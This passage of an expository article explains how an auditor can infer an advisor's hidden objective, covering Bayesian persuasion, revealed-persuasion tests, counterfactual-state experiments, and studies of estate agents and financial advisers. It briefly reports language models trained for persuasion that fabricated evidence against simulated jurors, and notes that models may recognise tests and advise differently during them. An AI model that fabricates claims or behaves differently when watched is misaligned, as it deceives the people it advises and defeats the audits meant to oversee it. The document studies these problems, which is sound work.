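# Auditing an Advisor's Objective with Counterfactual States and Altered Receivers

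## How an advisor can steer people who judge its advice rationally

People often take advice from a party that knows more than they do, as when an investor consults a broker, a shopper asks a salesman, or someone asks an AI language model. The advisor may have the same goals as the person it advises, or it may have others, such as earning a commission. Auditing an advisor's objective means working out, from the advice it gives, which ranking of outcomes that advice serves.

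*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a self-interested advisor can succeed without lying and without gullible people. It can raise its sales among people who know about the commission, know exactly how it chooses its recommendations, and get the probabilities right every time. This makes its objective harder to audit than if it had to rely on lies or gullibility. The paper's model supplies most of the vocabulary for the subject.

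### The model

The *state* is what the advice is about, such as whether a product is good or bad. The *prior* is the probability that everyone assigns to each state before any advice arrives. With only two states, we can describe the prior by μ, the probability that the product is good. The *advisor* (economists say "sender") observes the state and sends a signal. Its *signalling scheme* is the rule that sets the probability of each signal in each state. The *receiver* is the person or program that gets the signal and then acts. The advisor and the receiver each have payoffs that depend on the action and the state, and these payoffs may conflict.

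A later review, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), gives the order of events. The advisor picks a signalling scheme, and the receiver learns which one. The state is drawn at random from the prior, and then a signal is drawn with the probabilities the scheme sets for that state. The receiver sees the signal, updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff for her.

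Dughmi and Xu (2016) point out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* that a signal, whether a letter grade, a star rating or three paragraphs of prose, means only what a receiver who knows the scheme should believe after seeing it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an advisor can therefore use signals that only recommend an action and still achieve anything it could with a more elaborate set. It can merge all the signals that lead to the same action without changing anyone's behaviour.

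The recommendations do have to be worth following. A receiver who hears "do a" considers all the cases in which the advisor would have said "do a", and obeys only if a serves her at least as well, on average over those cases, as any alternative b. Write π(a|ω) for the probability that the advisor recommends a in state ω, μ(ω) for the prior probability of that state, and r(a, ω) for the receiver's payoff. The condition is

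Σ μ(ω) π(a|ω) r(a, ω) ≥ Σ μ(ω) π(a|ω) r(b, ω), for every action b,

where both sums run over the states. The advisor's problem is then to choose the probabilities π that maximise its own expected payoff while satisfying these inequalities. By convention, a receiver who is exactly indifferent does what the advisor prefers.

### A commission on every sale

Suppose a product has a 30% chance of being good, and a receiver buys it if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. The advisor knows whether the product is good and earns a fixed commission on each purchase. The numbers match Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, in which 30% of defendants are guilty, a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and a prosecutor wants convictions.

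Suppose that out of 100 products, 30 are good and 70 are bad. If the advisor keeps quiet, nobody buys, since the 0.3 chance that a product is good is below the receiver's threshold of 0.5. If it recommends only the good ones, it sells 30. If it recommends everything, the recommendation carries no information and nobody buys. But if it recommends all 30 good products and 30 of the bad ones, picked at random, a receiver who knows this rule works out that half of the recommended products are good. That just meets her threshold, so she buys, and the advisor sells 60.

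| Signalling scheme | Products sold, of 100 | Chance that a recommended product is good | Right decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | none recommended | 70 |
| Recommend everything | 0 | 0.3 | 70 |
| Recommend only the good products | 30 | 1 | 100 |
| Recommend every good product and 3/7 of the bad ones | 60 | 0.5 | 70 |

(A right decision means buying a good product or leaving a bad one.)

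For the general case, let t be the receiver's buying threshold and q the share of bad products that the advisor recommends. After a recommendation, the chance that the product is good is μ / (μ + (1−μ)q). The advisor wants q as large as possible while this chance stays at or above t, which gives

q = min(1, μ(1−t) / ((1−μ)t)).

With μ = 0.3 and t = 0.5, the fraction is 0.15/0.35, or 3/7, and 3/7 of 70 bad products is the 30 in the example. The cap of 1 applies when μ is at least t, because receivers would then buy without any advice and the advisor can recommend everything. When μ is below t, the share of products sold, μ + (1−μ)q, simplifies to μ/t. The advisor recommends fewer bad products to a more demanding receiver, who has a higher t.

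The advisor can't do better than this. It recommends every good product, because withholding one would lose a sale and make its recommendations less credible. If receivers strictly preferred to buy on hearing a recommendation, the advisor could recommend a few more bad products without losing any buyers. It therefore adds bad products until receivers are exactly indifferent between buying and not buying.

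A rational receiver's belief can go up or down, but Bayes' rule requires its average over all the signals she might get to equal the prior. Here her belief rises to 0.5 in 60% of cases and falls to zero in the other 40%, so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rationality puts no other restriction on the distribution of beliefs an advisor can produce. The advisor profits because belief can change by any amount, while the decision to buy changes only at a threshold. Bad news loses it no sales, since the people who receive it wouldn't have bought at the prior either.

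The last column of the table shows that receivers who get this advice decide correctly 70 times in 100, exactly as often as receivers who get none. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, find the same thing when an AI system advises a human who must guess a string of yes-or-no facts, and the AI's objective is to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. They prove that if the facts are independent, the human does no better than with the prior alone. If the facts are correlated, she can do better, but her score is at most 1.5 times what it would be without advice. The largest gain they construct, with six facts, is a factor of 39/31, about 1.26. Being rational therefore protects receivers from loss, but doesn't guarantee that they benefit from what the advisor knows.

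### Why no single recommendation need be a lie

A receiver who knows the advisor's rule infers from "I recommend this" that the product has an even chance of being good. This is correct because half of the recommended products are good, so the recommendation is not a false statement even when the product is bad.

The advisor can steer people even without knowing the state. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must then by law report the results in full. A commercial advisor can similarly design a quality check that all good products and 3/7 of bad products pass. It reports truthfully which products passed, so it steers people only through the design of the check.

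An auditor who holds one recommendation of a bad product therefore holds very little. A long record is better, since she can see that the errors all run one way, with 30 bad products recommended and no good one held back. Even this fits an honest advisor whose only available test happens to be that lax. (If the advisor writes "this product is good" and knows that it is bad, then it has lied, and an auditor who knows the state can show it. The difficult case is the advisor that never has to.)

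### How closely real advisors fit

The model relies heavily on commitment, meaning that the advisor sticks to its rule and receivers know the rule. Without commitment, the advisor in the example would always prefer to recommend a product even when it was bad, receivers would expect this, and sales would fall to zero.

Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the commitment assumption for settings where law or public procedure binds the advisor, such as registered clinical trials, or the American rule that prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the accused. Kamenica adds school grading. A school may know each student's ability, but the model requires only that employers know its grading policy, and they do. Dughmi and Xu mention a looser form of commitment, in which an advisor that deals with people repeatedly has to weigh today's sale against its future credibility. Even without commitment,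 the model sets an upper limit on the advisor's gain, because Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication would give it a larger one, so it could make at most sixty sales to rational receivers.

A language model need not be an exact optimiser of this kind. Training may leave it with a rough tendency to favour some outcome, and nothing guarantees that it computes 3/7 or anything close. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had seven models argue for contested claims to another model, which rated its support on a seven-point scale. The receiver's average shift ranged from 0.01 to 0.23 points after one message and from 0.23 to 1.27 after three rounds of argument, and stronger models generally moved it further. The receiver mattered at least as much. With a single message, DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive of the seven, shifted Llama-3.1-8B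 by 0.23 points and Mistral-7B by 1.48. Two perfect Bayesians with the same prior and the same decision would not differ like that. All of these models are now old, so the size of these shifts is a poor guide to current systems.

Real models also break the assumption of truthful signals. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small language models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. The reward depended almost entirely on how far a juror, also a language model, moved toward conviction. Against jurors who began with a 10% belief in conviction, the prosecutors went from about one fabricated claim per case to more than six, by a judging model's count, and the average rise in the jurors' belief reached 0.86. A Bayesian juror who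 had a sound prior and knew how the prosecutor operated could not move that far in one direction on average, so these jurors were far too sceptical at the start or far too trusting afterwards, and probably some of both.

An auditor can catch a clumsy advisor that invents evidence more easily than she can catch the one in the model. But she can't assume that an advisor with a commission will follow the formula for q, so a departure from the formula doesn't show that the advisor has no commission.

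### What it means to identify an objective

An adviser may steer a client for reasons other than greed. Dughmi and Xu describe a financial adviser who cares about long-term returns and a client who cares only about short-term ones. Each of two stocks is equally likely to be poor, moderate or high in the short run, and only moderate stocks do well over the long run. If the adviser tells the client everything or nothing, the expected long-term return is 1/3. If the adviser instead recommends the moderate stock when exactly one of the two is moderate, and otherwise picks at random, the client willingly follows the advice and the expected long-term return rises to 5/9. This adviser withholds information to get its way, just as the seller does, so an auditor who detects steering still has to identify its purpose.

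Economists and statisticians call succeeding at the second "identification". *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) says that data identify an unknown quantity if we would know it given unlimited data of the kind we collect. If we wouldn't, gathering more of the same data won't help. The dictionary entry *identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) puts the same idea in terms of rival explanations. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same distribution of data, and a feature is identifiable if it is the same in all equivalent explanations. The data therefore identify an advisor's objective when no materially different objective would produce the same data. A difference that doesn't affect the advice isn't material, such as a doubled commission that changes only the advisor's payoff.

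Other important differences in objective are just as invisible. Suppose an advisor values each sale at 1, like the pure commission-seller, but also gives half weight to the buyer's interests, counting +1 when she buys a good product and −1 when she buys a bad one. It gets 1.5 from selling a good product and 0.5 from selling a bad one. Because both are positive, it also wants as many sales of each kind as receivers will accept, and it recommends the same 3/7 of the bad products. Even a million records would not distinguish the two advisors. The records establish only that the advisor gives the buyer's interests no more than full weight, since an advisor that gave them more would lose from every bad sale and would recommend only good products.

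Mensch (2025), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, runs into an extreme form of the problem. His analyst knows the prior and the receiver's payoffs, and sees how often the receiver takes each action in each state. If the recommendations are worth following, any such dataset is consistent with an advisor that doesn't care what anybody does, because every scheme is optimal for an indifferent advisor. Mensch has to rule this out by assuming that the advisor shares information only when it strictly gains by doing so. This fits Lewbel's general remark that identification always needs a model, meaning restrictions that the investigator imposes.

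### Seeing and setting

How much an auditor can identify depends on the data she has. She may see the signals an advisor sends, the actions receivers take and, perhaps only later, the states, as when a product turns out to be bad. *Passive observation* is inference from such records of ordinary use, without the auditor arranging anything.

The auditor may also be able to choose some variables herself. Lewbel distinguishes data in which the investigator only observes the variables from data in which she chooses one, such as the temperature of an experiment, and records what follows. In an *interventional audit*, the auditor can set the state by describing to the advisor a product that she has invented or altered (a *counterfactual state*), so that she knows the right advice beforehand. She can set the *receiver profile*, which is what the advisor learns or infers about a receiver's needs,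 beliefs, wealth and scepticism. She can also set the query, for instance by choosing the question and its wording at random. Doing this with human advisors usually requires actors and a cover story, but with a language model it requires little more than typing. Either kind of data may cover one receiver at a time or several at once, which adds complications.

People disagree about whether the auditor should use these powers. Some say she should only watch, because the advice an advisor gives in ordinary use is the conduct in question. Others say she should experiment, because the record of ordinary use is consistent with too many different objectives. A third view is that a clean test result is weak evidence, because an advisor that recognises a test, as some language models can, may give different advice while it lasts.

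## The case for watching the advice actually given

People who want the auditor to watch the advice actually given argue that this directly serves the purpose of an audit. If a commission leads customers to buy bad products, the harm comes from the advice they received, and the auditor can measure it directly by using records to count how many people bought bad products and what it cost them. A test shows what advice an invented customer gets, so the auditor must also argue that real customers would have got the same advice.

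An auditor who only reads the records afterwards also adds no odd question or implausible customer that the advisor could recognise as a test. The advisor may know that someone will read the records, and behave better because of it, but that better behaviour is toward real customers, which is the point of auditing it.

Ordinary receivers already differ in what they believe, what they can afford and how much persuading they need, whereas an experimenter has to create such differences. An advisor that wants sales must adapt to them in predictable ways. In the running example, the formula for q implies that the paid advisor recommends 3/7 of the bad products to receivers who buy at a 50% chance of quality, but only 2/7 to those who buy at 60%. An auditor can look for such patterns in the advice actually given, without running an experiment.

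Since the 1960s, economists have checked whether any stable set of preferences could have produced a consumer's purchases at the recorded prices. Mensch extends this method to advisors and gives the most exact account so far of what an auditor can learn by watching.

### From choices to beliefs

Mensch's auditor can work without seeing the advice or even knowing that an advisor exists. She needs the prior, the receivers' payoffs and a record of their choices in each state. The records may cover several *menus*, where a menu is the set of actions open to a receiver.

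From these she works out what receivers must have believed. She can treat each action as the response to a single recommendation, since merging the signals behind it changes nobody's behaviour. Write σ(a|ω) for the share of receivers who take action a in state ω, and μ(ω) for the prior. The *revealed posterior* of action a is the probability of each state among the cases in which receivers took a:

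p_a(ω) = σ(a|ω) μ(ω) / Σ σ(a|ω′) μ(ω′),

where the sum runs over all states ω′. In the running example, the revealed posterior is a 0.5 chance of quality for buying and 0 for declining.

The records must then meet two conditions. Economists call one of them No Improving Action Switches, or NIAS. It repeats the earlier condition that a recommendation be worth following, with the revealed posterior as the receiver's belief:

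Σ r(a, ω) p_a(ω) ≥ Σ r(b, ω) p_a(ω), for every b on the menu.

If only 40% of the products receivers bought were good, NIAS would fail, and the auditor would conclude that the receivers had misread the advice or that she had misjudged what they wanted. NIAS concerns only the receivers and places no restriction on the advisor's motives.

### When an advisor wastes information

The condition on the advisor comes from Mensch and depends on his assumption that the advisor informs people only when it strictly gains by doing so. So if the advisor does inform people, leaving them all at the prior would have been worse for the advisor.

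Suppose the auditor can find another way to distribute information that leads to the same actions in the same states, equally often, but leaves some receivers with no information. An advisor's payoff depends only on actions and states, so an advisor with any objective would be equally well off under this scheme. But it could then gain by informing those receivers, so the recorded scheme was not its best. The condition No Balanced Prior/Outer Point Signals (NBPS) requires that no such redistribution exists.

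Mensch gives an example with four actions, which we can picture as four sizes of order for a product that is good with probability p. The receiver gets 1 − p from ordering nothing, 0.9 − 0.5p from a small order, 0.6 from a medium order and −1 + 2p from a large one. She therefore orders nothing when p is below 0.2, places a small order between 0.2 and 0.6, a medium order between 0.6 and 0.8, and a large order above 0.8. The prior is 0.5, so without advice she places a small order.

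In the records, receivers place small orders at a revealed posterior of 0.4 and medium orders at 0.8. The posteriors must average to the prior of 0.5, so out of 100 receivers, 75 are at 0.4 and 25 are at 0.8. The advisor could instead bring 25 of those 75 down to 0.2 and tell the other 50 nothing, leaving them at 0.5. The average over the 75 would still be 0.4, and all of them would still be willing to place a small order (at 0.2 they are indifferent between a small order and none), so the advisor would be as well off as before, whatever its objective. An advisor that benefits from persuasion could then gain by using the recorded scheme on the 50 who were told nothing, so it would not have chosen the recorded scheme in the first place.

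Mensch also gives one possible set of payoffs for the advisor in this example. With those payoffs, saying nothing earns the advisor 0.2 on average, the recorded scheme earns 0.5, and the best scheme, which moves half of the receivers to 0.2 and half to 0.8, earns 0.8. The argument against the recorded scheme doesn't depend on these payoffs, so an auditor can use it without knowing the advisor's objective.

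### The general test

In general the auditor would have to search infinitely many redistributions, but a result by the economists Lipnowski and Mathevet makes the search finite. The beliefs at which an action is best for the receiver form a region with flat sides, which is an interval when there are two states. Splitting a belief inside the region into beliefs at its corners changes neither the action nor the advisor's average payoff. The auditor therefore only needs to consider the corners (the "outer points" in the condition's name) and the prior.

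For each menu i, let m_i(a) be the amount of action a that she takes out of the records, at its revealed posterior p_{i,a}. Let n_i(a, p) be the amount that she puts back at belief p, which has to be a corner of the region for a, or the prior if a is best there. NBPS holds if no non-negative amounts satisfy all of the following:

Σ_i m_i(a) p_{i,a} = Σ_i Σ_p n_i(a, p) p, for every action a;

Σ_a m_i(a) p_{i,a} = Σ_a Σ_p n_i(a, p) p, for every menu i;

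Σ_i Σ_a n_i(a, μ) > 0, counting only menus where the records had nobody at the prior.

The equation for each action keeps its total frequency across menus unchanged in every state. The equation for each menu keeps beliefs at that menu consistent with Bayes' rule. The inequality ensures that someone's beliefs return to the prior.

Mensch proves (Theorem 1) that records are consistent with an advisor that persuades because it gains from persuasion if and only if they satisfy both NIAS and NBPS. The argument above shows why such an advisor must satisfy NBPS. The converse uses Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. It implies that either a redistribution exists or there are payoffs for the advisor that make every recorded scheme optimal. The auditor can run the search as a linear program, which is quick when there are few states, but the number of corners can become very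 large when there are many.

### How little one menu rules out

Mensch proves in Proposition 3 that, with a single menu, NBPS can fail only if two conditions hold. The advice must change beliefs, and some action that receivers would have been willing to take without advice must have a revealed posterior that could move further from the prior while the action stayed optimal. The small order in the example was such an action, because its posterior of 0.4 could move down to 0.2. An action that receivers would take only because of the advice can have any posterior that satisfies NIAS.

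In the running example, receivers who get no advice don't buy. NBPS therefore restricts only the products they decline, and it holds as long as none of those is good. An advisor that recommends every good product passes if it also recommends any share of the bad ones from zero to 3/7, so both the perfectly candid advisor and the paid one pass.

On one menu, the exact test lets almost any amount of steering through, yet it fails a greedy advisor for a single oversight. Suppose the paid advisor overlooks one good product and sells 29 good and 29 bad. Receivers now decline 42 products, one of them good, so the revealed posterior of declining is 1/42 instead of 0. The record fails because this posterior could move further from the prior. Mensch acknowledges that real decisions are noisy and that any application must allow for error.

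### What several menus add

Records from several menus rule out more objectives, because a single objective has to fit them all. Suppose actions a, b and c give the receiver payoffs of 2 − 3p, 1 and 3p − 1, and the prior is 0.5. With all three available, a is best when p is below 1/3, c is best when p is above 2/3, and b is best in between. Some receivers choose among all three, others only between a and b, and others only between b and c. Mensch's Example 3 gives revealed posteriors for each menu, shown here for six receivers per menu.

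| Menu | Recorded choices | The same choices after redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3 choose a at 1/3; 3 choose c at 2/3 | 3 choose a at 0; 3 choose c at 1 |
| a, b | 3 choose a at 0; 3 choose b at 1 | 3 choose a at 1/3; 2 choose b at 1/2; 1 chooses b at 1 |
| b, c | 3 choose b at 0; 3 choose c at 1 | 2 choose b at 1/2; 1 chooses b at 0; 3 choose c at 2/3 |

Each menu passes when tested alone. Receivers without advice would choose b, and wherever the records show them choosing b, their posterior is already 0 or 1 and can't move further. But the auditor can also swap beliefs between menus, as in the last column. Beliefs on each menu still average to the prior, and over all 18 receivers each action still occurs equally often in each state. Four receivers now have no information about the state. The advisor's total payoff is unchanged, whatever its objective, even though it has given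 up gains on two menus. At least one recorded scheme therefore wasn't optimal.

A passive auditor sees the menu of options change whenever an option is out of stock or a client can't afford it. She has to assume that the advisor's objective stays the same when the menu changes, and that receivers with different menus want the same things.

### The objectives that remain

If the records pass, Proposition 4 in Mensch describes the objectives that remain possible. If two objectives fit the records, so does any weighted average of them. The auditor can also multiply the advisor's payoffs by a positive number, or add an amount that depends only on the state, without affecting the fit. Records of advice can therefore show what the advisor wants receivers to do about products, but not whether it would like the products to be good.

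In the running example, we can use this freedom to set the advisor's payoff from no sale to zero. Let G be its payoff from selling a good product and B its payoff from selling a bad one. If it recommends every good product, the conditions for an optimal scheme give the following.

| Share of bad products recommended | Objectives that fit |
|---|---|
| None | G is positive; B is zero or negative |
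| More than none, less than 3/7 | G is positive; B is exactly zero |
| 3/7 | B is zero or positive; G + B is positive |

The bottom row includes the pure commission-seller, for which G and B are equal, the advisor that gives half weight to the buyer's interests, and an advisor that wants to do harm. The harmful advisor, with G = −1 and B = 2, dislikes selling good products and likes selling bad ones. Receivers follow its recommendations only if at least half of the recommended products are good, so it has to sell a good product for each bad one. Each such pair is worth +1 to it, so it makes as many pairs as it can, which is 30, and its records match the commission-seller's exactly.

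The advisor's payoffs from actions that receivers never take are even less restricted. The auditor can lower such a payoff as far as she likes and the objective will still fit. If no belief would make the action the receiver's best choice on any menu, Mensch's test doesn't restrict the payoff from it at all. For example, an advisor might want clients to sign their savings over to it more than it wants anything else, but the auditor couldn't detect this from the records if no belief would lead a client to do so.

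The auditor can learn more if she has reason to think that the advisor wants only certain actions, whatever the state, as a seller on a flat commission does. Mensch's Theorem 2 gives a stricter test for this case, because the redistribution has to preserve only how often each action occurs overall. The candid advisor, for example, sells 30 good products and nothing else. If it cared only about sales, it could have made the same 30 sales with 15 good products and 15 bad ones, revealed 20 other products as bad, and said nothing about the remaining 50, of which 15 are good. Those 50 are as promising as the original 100, so it could have gone on to sell some of them. It didn't, so it wasn't interested only in sales. The same reasoning excludes any advisor that sells less than 3/7 of the bad products, and only the commission-seller's exact scheme passes.

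Mensch's Theorem 4 extends the main test to records in which the prior varies, by applying both conditions to each pair of menu and prior. In the running example, if the share of good products rose from 30% to 40%, the commission-seller would recommend 2/3 of the bad ones instead of 3/7, and at 50% it would recommend every product. If the auditor has records from all three markets, the advisor has to get each of these shares right.

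### Watching advisors who also act for themselves

Hardly anyone has applied tests of this kind outside the laboratory, as Mensch notes. Passive studies of real advisors have mostly used a simpler method, comparing what advisors do for themselves with what they do for clients. This is possible because some advisors face the same decisions as their clients, and there is little doubt whose interests they serve when they act for themselves.

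Estate agents are the best-known case. An agent who keeps 1.5% of the price gets only $165 for raising the price of a $300,000 house by $11,000, and may need extra weeks of work to do it. He does better by persuading the client to accept an early offer. When he sells his own house, he keeps the whole increase. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared sales of agents' own houses with sales of clients' houses. After controlling for the recorded features of the houses, they found that agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Both differences are consistent with the agents' incentives. The study used real sales and needed no cover story.

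The controls are the weak point, because agents' houses may be better in ways that the data don't record. Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, developed a way to control for the information in written text, and the premium on agents' houses dissipated. In an earlier version, *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?* (Liu, Nowak and Smith, 2018), agents in Phoenix and Atlanta appeared to sell their own houses for 3 to 4% more when the text was left out, close to the original estimate. This is a serious objection to the price result. The extra days on the market are harder to explain by a nicer house, though an unusual house might also take longer to sell.

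The same comparison has also cleared advisors of suspicion. Canadian fund advisors earn commissions on the funds they sell, and their clients hold expensive funds and trade too often. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) compares the personal portfolios of 3,276 such advisors with the accounts of 488,263 clients. The advisors made the same mistakes with their own money. Their funds charged an average of 2.43% a year, against 2.36% for their clients' funds, and both groups earned risk-adjusted returns of about −3% a year after fees.

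The advisers kept buying bad funds after they left the industry, which suggests they hadn't held them just to win their clients' trust. The average adviser would also have earned more by copying his clients' portfolios. Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that many advisers sincerely believed in their bad advice, so removing the conflict of interest would improve it less than regulators hope. But an earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), reports that advisers sometimes made trades that benefited only themselves.

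Seeing what the advisers do with their own money keeps the auditor from wrongly blaming the commissions, as she probably would have if she had seen only the clients' accounts. This comparison is hard to make for a language model, which has no house to sell or pension to invest.

### What ordinary records leave out

An auditor who can't compare the advisor with itself needs to know the states, and ordinary records often omit them. A customer finds out that a product is bad after she buys it, but nobody finds out about the products she declined. In the running example, the auditor might see 60 sales, half of them of good products, and nothing about the other 40 products. If the auditor knows that 30 of the 100 products were good, she can infer that the other 40 were all bad. If she doesn't, the same sales could also come from an advisor that picked 60 products at random in a market where half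 were good.

Mensch writes that the auditor also needs the priors, the receivers' preferences, and enough decisions by people with the same preferences facing the same menu. He suggests that a news website might supply these. A company with a political slant chooses which stories to run, where to place them and how to word the headlines, and it can track who clicks on what. The proposal is hypothetical, and the auditor would still have to make assumptions about what readers believed and wanted. If she has only separate totals for states and actions, without knowing which action went with which state, existing methods let her check a version of NIAS but not how the advisor chose what to reveal.

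An auditor can sometimes estimate the prior from people the advisor hasn't reached. The cable channel Fox News launched in 1996 and was available in about 30% of American towns by 2000. Liao (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of A Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, used votes in the towns without it to estimate what voters believed beforehand, and votes in the towns with it to estimate how the channel changed those beliefs. By this estimate, the channel gave voters very little information but shifted the vote by a significant margin. The method works only if voters in both groups of towns started with the same beliefs. Liao also estimates only the signalling scheme and doesn't try to recover the channel's objective, which could combine winning elections with attracting viewers.

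Even perfect records can fail to distinguish an honest advisor from a paid one. Suppose an honest advisor recommends whatever its quality sensor passes, and the sensor passes every good product but also, by mistake, 3/7 of the bad ones. Its records are identical to the paid advisor's. They satisfy NIAS and NBPS, and they pass the stricter test for an advisor that cares only about sales. Mensch's theorem shows that a persuader could have produced these records, but the honest advisor produced them without trying to persuade anyone.

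A defender of watching can reply that it would be a strange coincidence for the sensor's error rate to equal the persuader's optimum. This is a fair point if there are many thousands of records. But with only 70 bad products on record, sensors that pass anywhere from about a third to a half of them could look much the same by chance. A real paid advisor may also follow the formula only roughly, so the auditor can't insist on a precise match.

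A better reply is to use the natural variation among receivers. The paid advisor should recommend fewer bad products to more demanding receivers, whereas the sensor makes the same mistakes for everybody. If the auditor finds that 3/7 of bad products are recommended to receivers who buy at 50% confidence, but only 2/7 to those who buy at 60%, she seems to have caught the advisor tailoring its advice.

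But nobody assigned these receivers to their products at random. Demanding customers may shop for different things, such as kitchen scales instead of vitamin pills, and a sensor may be better at spotting a bad scale than a bad pill. If the sensor passes 2/7 of the bad scales and 3/7 of the bad pills, the honest advisor again produces the paid advisor's records. Conversely, if demanding customers ask about products that are harder to judge, an honest advisor will make more mistakes with them, and this difference could conceal a real tendency to exploit trusting customers. The auditor can compare customers who asked about the same product, but she can adjust only for differences that the records contain, as the dispute over agents' houses showed.

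Sometimes events break the link between receivers' own preferences and the advice they get. Linnainmaa and colleagues worried that investors who like chasing past returns might simply choose advisors who do the same, so they looked at clients who had to change advisors because the old one died, retired or resigned, usually passing on all of his clients. After allowing for each client's own habits, they still found that the advisor had a strong influence on how clients traded. This is good evidence that the advice mattered, and it required no intervention. But it doesn't separate a paid advisor from an honest one with a bad sensor, because clients who move to either will start buying bad products. To distinguish the two, an auditor would have to tell the advisor that a product is bad and see whether the advisor still recommends it.

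## The case for testing with invented states and receivers

Experimenters want the auditor to test the advisor with invented cases because the product, the customer and the question all vary at once in ordinary records, so she can't be sure which one the advisor responded to. If she sets them herself, she can change one and keep the rest the same. Any difference in the advice, beyond chance, must then come from that change.

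The auditor doesn't need to list everything that might matter. If she tosses a coin to decide which customer profile the advisor sees, the two groups of queries will be alike, on average, even in features she never thought of, which statistical controls can't achieve.

### What the auditor can set

An advisor may recommend a bad product because it doesn't know the product is bad. To rule out ignorance, the auditor uses a counterfactual state. She invents a product with a defect that no competent advisor could miss, or reverses a single fact about a real one, for example by saying that a kitchen scale failed an accuracy test it actually passed. Because she sets the state, she also learns about products the advisor tells people not to buy, which sales records leave out.

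An advisor may also have a fixed habit, such as always recommending the best-known brand, that happens to favour sales. To test for this, the auditor keeps the product the same and alters the receiver profile. If the advisor is only following a habit, it will give the same advice to customers who are easy to persuade and those who are hard to persuade. The auditor has to choose the altered feature carefully, because honest advice should change with a customer's needs but not with her gullibility.

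Selection is a problem because customers choose what to ask about. This is why the honest advisor whose sensor passed 2/7 of the bad kitchen scales and 3/7 of the bad vitamin pills appeared to exploit trusting customers. The auditor can rule out this explanation by drawing the product at random for each profile, so that both profiles ask about scales half the time and pills half the time. The honest advisor then recommends 5/14 of the bad products to both. The paid advisor still recommends 3/7 to the trusting customers and 2/7 to the demanding ones, whichever product they ask about. The auditor can also draw the wording at random, since trusting customers may phrase their questions in a way that invites a yes.

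### Separating the paid advisor from the honest one

Two experiments can distinguish the paid advisor in the running example from an honest advisor whose faulty sensor passes 3/7 of the bad products, even though ordinary records could not.

| What the auditor sets | Bad products the paid advisor recommends | Bad products the honest advisor recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product; receiver buys at 50% | 3/7 | 3/7 |
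| Ordinary product; receiver buys at 75% | 1/7 | 3/7 |
| Unmistakably bad product; receiver buys at 50% | 3/7 | 0 |

When the receiver's threshold rises to 0.75, the formula for q gives (0.3 × 0.25) / (0.7 × 0.75), or 1/7. The paid advisor now recommends 30 good products and 10 bad ones, because no one follows its recommendations unless three quarters of them are good. The honest advisor's share stays at 3/7.

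Making the state unmistakable has the opposite effect. The paid advisor doesn't change its behavior, because it already knew which products were bad. The honest advisor stops relying on its sensor, which it used only because it had nothing better.

Both experiments have to be set up carefully. A more thoughtful honest advisor might realise that only half of the products its sensor passes are good, and so recommend nothing to a receiver who needs to be 75% sure. The share of bad products it recommends would then also fall, to zero. The auditor can tell it from a paid advisor by including some good products, which only the paid advisor keeps recommending. When she makes a defect unmistakable, she has to show it to the advisor alone, for instance in a technical file. If the receiver can see it too, a paid advisor may give honest advice because it has no hope of a sale.

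### How many queries this takes

Researchers usually want a test that detects a real difference at least 80% of the time (its power) and raises a false alarm only 5% of the time (its significance level). Suppose the auditor compares two versions of a profile, and the advisor recommends a share p of bad products to one and p′ to the other. By the standard approximation, the number of bad-state queries she needs for each version is

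n = 7.85 × [p(1−p) + p′(1−p′)] / (p−p′)².

She needs about 36 queries for each version, or 72 in all, to tell 3/7 from 1/7. The number grows quickly as the gap narrows. If she had raised the threshold only to 0.6, so that the paid advisor's share fell to 2/7, she would need about 170 for each version. For a gap of five percentage points, she would need about 1,500. This is another reason to experiment, since an auditor can choose a contrast large enough to detect, while an observer is limited to the differences that exist among real customers.

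The test with unmistakably bad products needs even fewer trials. The paid advisor in the example recommends bad products 3/7 of the time, so the chance that it recommends none out of six is (4/7)⁶, or about 3.5%. Six refusals in a row are therefore fair evidence that the advisor being tested is not like the paid one.

These figures assume that the answers are independent. Ten answers from one human adviser provide less information than answers from ten different advisers, because the one adviser has his own opinions and remembers the last client. A language model can start each conversation with no memory of the others, which makes even 3,000 queries practical, but the auditor learns only about that model.

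### Undercover clients in Boston

Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar (2010), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, tested human advisers with altered receiver profiles. Between April and August 2008, their trained actors made 284 visits to financial advisers in the Boston area, posing as people who wanted help with about $50,000 or $100,000 of retirement savings. The researchers randomly assigned each actor one of four portfolios. *Redefining “Suitable” Financial Advice* (2018), by ideas42, a behavioural-science organisation that worked on the study, summarises it and explains whose interests each portfolio served.

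| The client's portfolio | Visits | Who benefits if the client keeps to it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in one industry that did well last year, with a wish for more like it | 103 | The adviser |
| 30% in the stock of the client's employer | 62 | Neither |
| A diversified mix of low-fee index funds and bonds | 49 | The client |
| All in a bank deposit, with no stated view | 70 | Control group |

The groups differ in size because the financial crisis forced the researchers to stop early, but random assignment still seems to have made them comparable. In every group the clients' average age was 39 or 40, their average assigned income was just over $80,000, and between 75% and 80% of them were women.

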